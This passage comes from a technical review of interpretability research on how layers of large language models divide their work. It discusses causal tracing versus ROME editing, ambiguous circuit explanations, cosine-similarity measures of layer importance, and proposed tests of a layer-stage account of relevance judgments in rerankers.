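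Csordás and colleagues also replaced the whole stream at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, erasing the tokens of an arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the network and had minimal effect after that. The relevance study has no such whole-stream test, but this result makes it more plausible that reading also ends early in relevance judgments. However, the erasure figures come from individual questions on other tasks.

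Some papers also report evidence for individual stages. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used causal interventions to locate detokenization mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined small models that run the same block of layers repeatedly, and found that each pass developed a cycle resembling the stages of an ordinary model. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found signs of stages in models for tabular data, but they overlapped and were distributed differently across the layers.

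Studies differ on the number of stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three: forming concepts, reasoning, and turning the result into text. Different divisions can all be useful descriptions of the same network, but the count depends partly on what researchers measure, so three peaks in a relevance experiment don't establish that there are three stages.

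### Editing, rival explanations and similarity

Hase and colleagues objected to localisation as a whole because they found that tracing effects barely predicted how well edits worked. They reasoned that if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to rewrite it. To test this, they used ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model asserts a chosen false fact, and compared its success with the tracing effect for each fact. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13. Across all the layers they edited, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

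Part of the explanation is that editing success varied little between most layers. ROME scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the rest. An edit can also override a fact without changing the place where the model normally retrieves it. Hase and colleagues tested a form of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing effects did then relate to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

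They still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but their result undermines the inference that a layer with a large effect is the one to change. It also undermines the reverse inference, so the gains from tuning a reranker's middle layers don't confirm that an untuned model judges relevance there.

A deeper problem is that several explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the team to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Different algorithms also scored perfectly on the causal test researchers use to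 confirm such explanations.

The crossed set of snowfall queries has nearly the same logical form, since a passage is relevant when its city and the query's city agree. Two algorithms could produce the answers:

| Passage | Query | Both New York | Both Boston | Only the passage is New York | Only the query is New York | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New York | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
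| New York | Boston | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Boston | New York | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Boston | Boston | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

One algorithm checks for agreement and outputs "yes" when either "both" column is 1, while the other checks for a mismatch and outputs "no" when either "only" column is 1. The answers alone can't distinguish them, and in the tiny networks even interventions on intermediate values sometimes failed to tell such algorithms apart.

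Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses. Researchers can accept any explanation that predicts or controls the model, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Prediction and control are enough for someone who only wants to know which heads to monitor. The claim that Llama first extracts information and then applies the instruction is about what the model actually does, so it needs to meet the stricter criteria. Large models may be less ambiguous than tiny ones, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

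Measuring the similarity between layers can cause a different error, which is to make an important layer look unimportant. A common score for a layer's importance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of its input and output, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction gets a low score. For example, a layer that changes (100, 0) to (100, 1) scores only 0.00005, but a later layer could multiply the second number by 200 and make that small change a large one. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a layer can have the lowest score in a network and still be indispensable. Layer 16 of the OLMo model looked unimportant by this score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over ten datasets.

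The similarity score ranked layers wrongly in 93.8 per cent of cases, but many of the errors were small, and a random order of 28 layers would put a layer in the wrong place 96.4 per cent of the time. The score's correlations with the real loss of accuracy are more informative: −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Lad and colleagues present blocks of similar layers as a sign of stages, using another measure of similarity that Hinostroza and colleagues didn't test. Caution about those blocks still seems sensible, since a small change between two layers can be the one that matters.

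Removing layers avoids this error but gives results that depend on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41 per cent of its accuracy on a maths dataset and about 1 per cent on a programming one. General maps of layer importance therefore can't replace a test on relevance prompts. Even a direct removal test can mislead, because backup components can compensate for the missing layer.

### The relevance account against the four requirements

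Liu and colleagues chose their layer ranges from the same curves they were using the ranges to explain. They gave a number for only one boundary, layer 15. That boundary appeared again on Natural Questions, which is a fair replication, although they hadn't stated it as a prediction. They gave no number for the boundary between the early and middle layers, so no result could show that it is in the wrong place. A new study could use the published curves to fix both boundaries in advance, for example at layers 5 and 15, and then test them on new queries and with the prompt's segments in a different order.

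The evidence that the layer ranges perform different operations varies by range. For the late layers, applying the output matrix to L31H1 gives "yes" and "no", which suggests that this head helps to write the answer. Heads such as L8H11 and L10H2 are good candidates for comparing the query with the document, but they are in the middle range, which the account assigns to the instruction. There is little support for that role because the instruction was the same in both runs. The early effects could reflect only which words are present.

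An experimenter could look for a clearer division by extending the snow-to-tax test described earlier, copying the last token's whole vector at each layer in turn. The first layer where the copy changes the answer to "yes" would mark the change from facts about a document to a transferable answer, though that answer might not be specific to relevance.

Liu and colleagues measured each layer's effect separately, which doesn't show whether later layers depend on earlier ones. Removing sets of heads showed that some are necessary, but not which rely on which. The general studies make it likely that later layers depend on the first half. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the inner layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B influence later computation more than the outermost layers do. Neither result shows that information about relevance passes through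 the middle range of layers in particular.

Restoring layer 0's MLP output at the documents in the pairwise prompt recovers 0.64 of the gap. To test whether the late layers depend on the middle ones, an experimenter could repeat this while holding the outputs at the query and instruction positions in layers 5 to 14 at their corrupted values. If the effect fell close to zero, the late layers would depend on those middle steps. If it stayed near 0.6, most of the information would be reaching the last token by another route.

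**The same order in single prompts.** The published effects are averages over 100 queries, so they can't show whether individual prompts typically follow the same order. The individual results behind those averages would be enough to find out, with no new runs. Since the design already fixes where the path begins and ends, the useful test is to count the prompts in which the query's effect peaks before the instruction's. If the order were random, about half the prompts would show this, and any count between 40 and 60 out of 100 would be unremarkable. A count of 90 would be good evidence for a common order, whereas a count near 55 would mean that the smooth progression in the averages describes hardly any single judgement.
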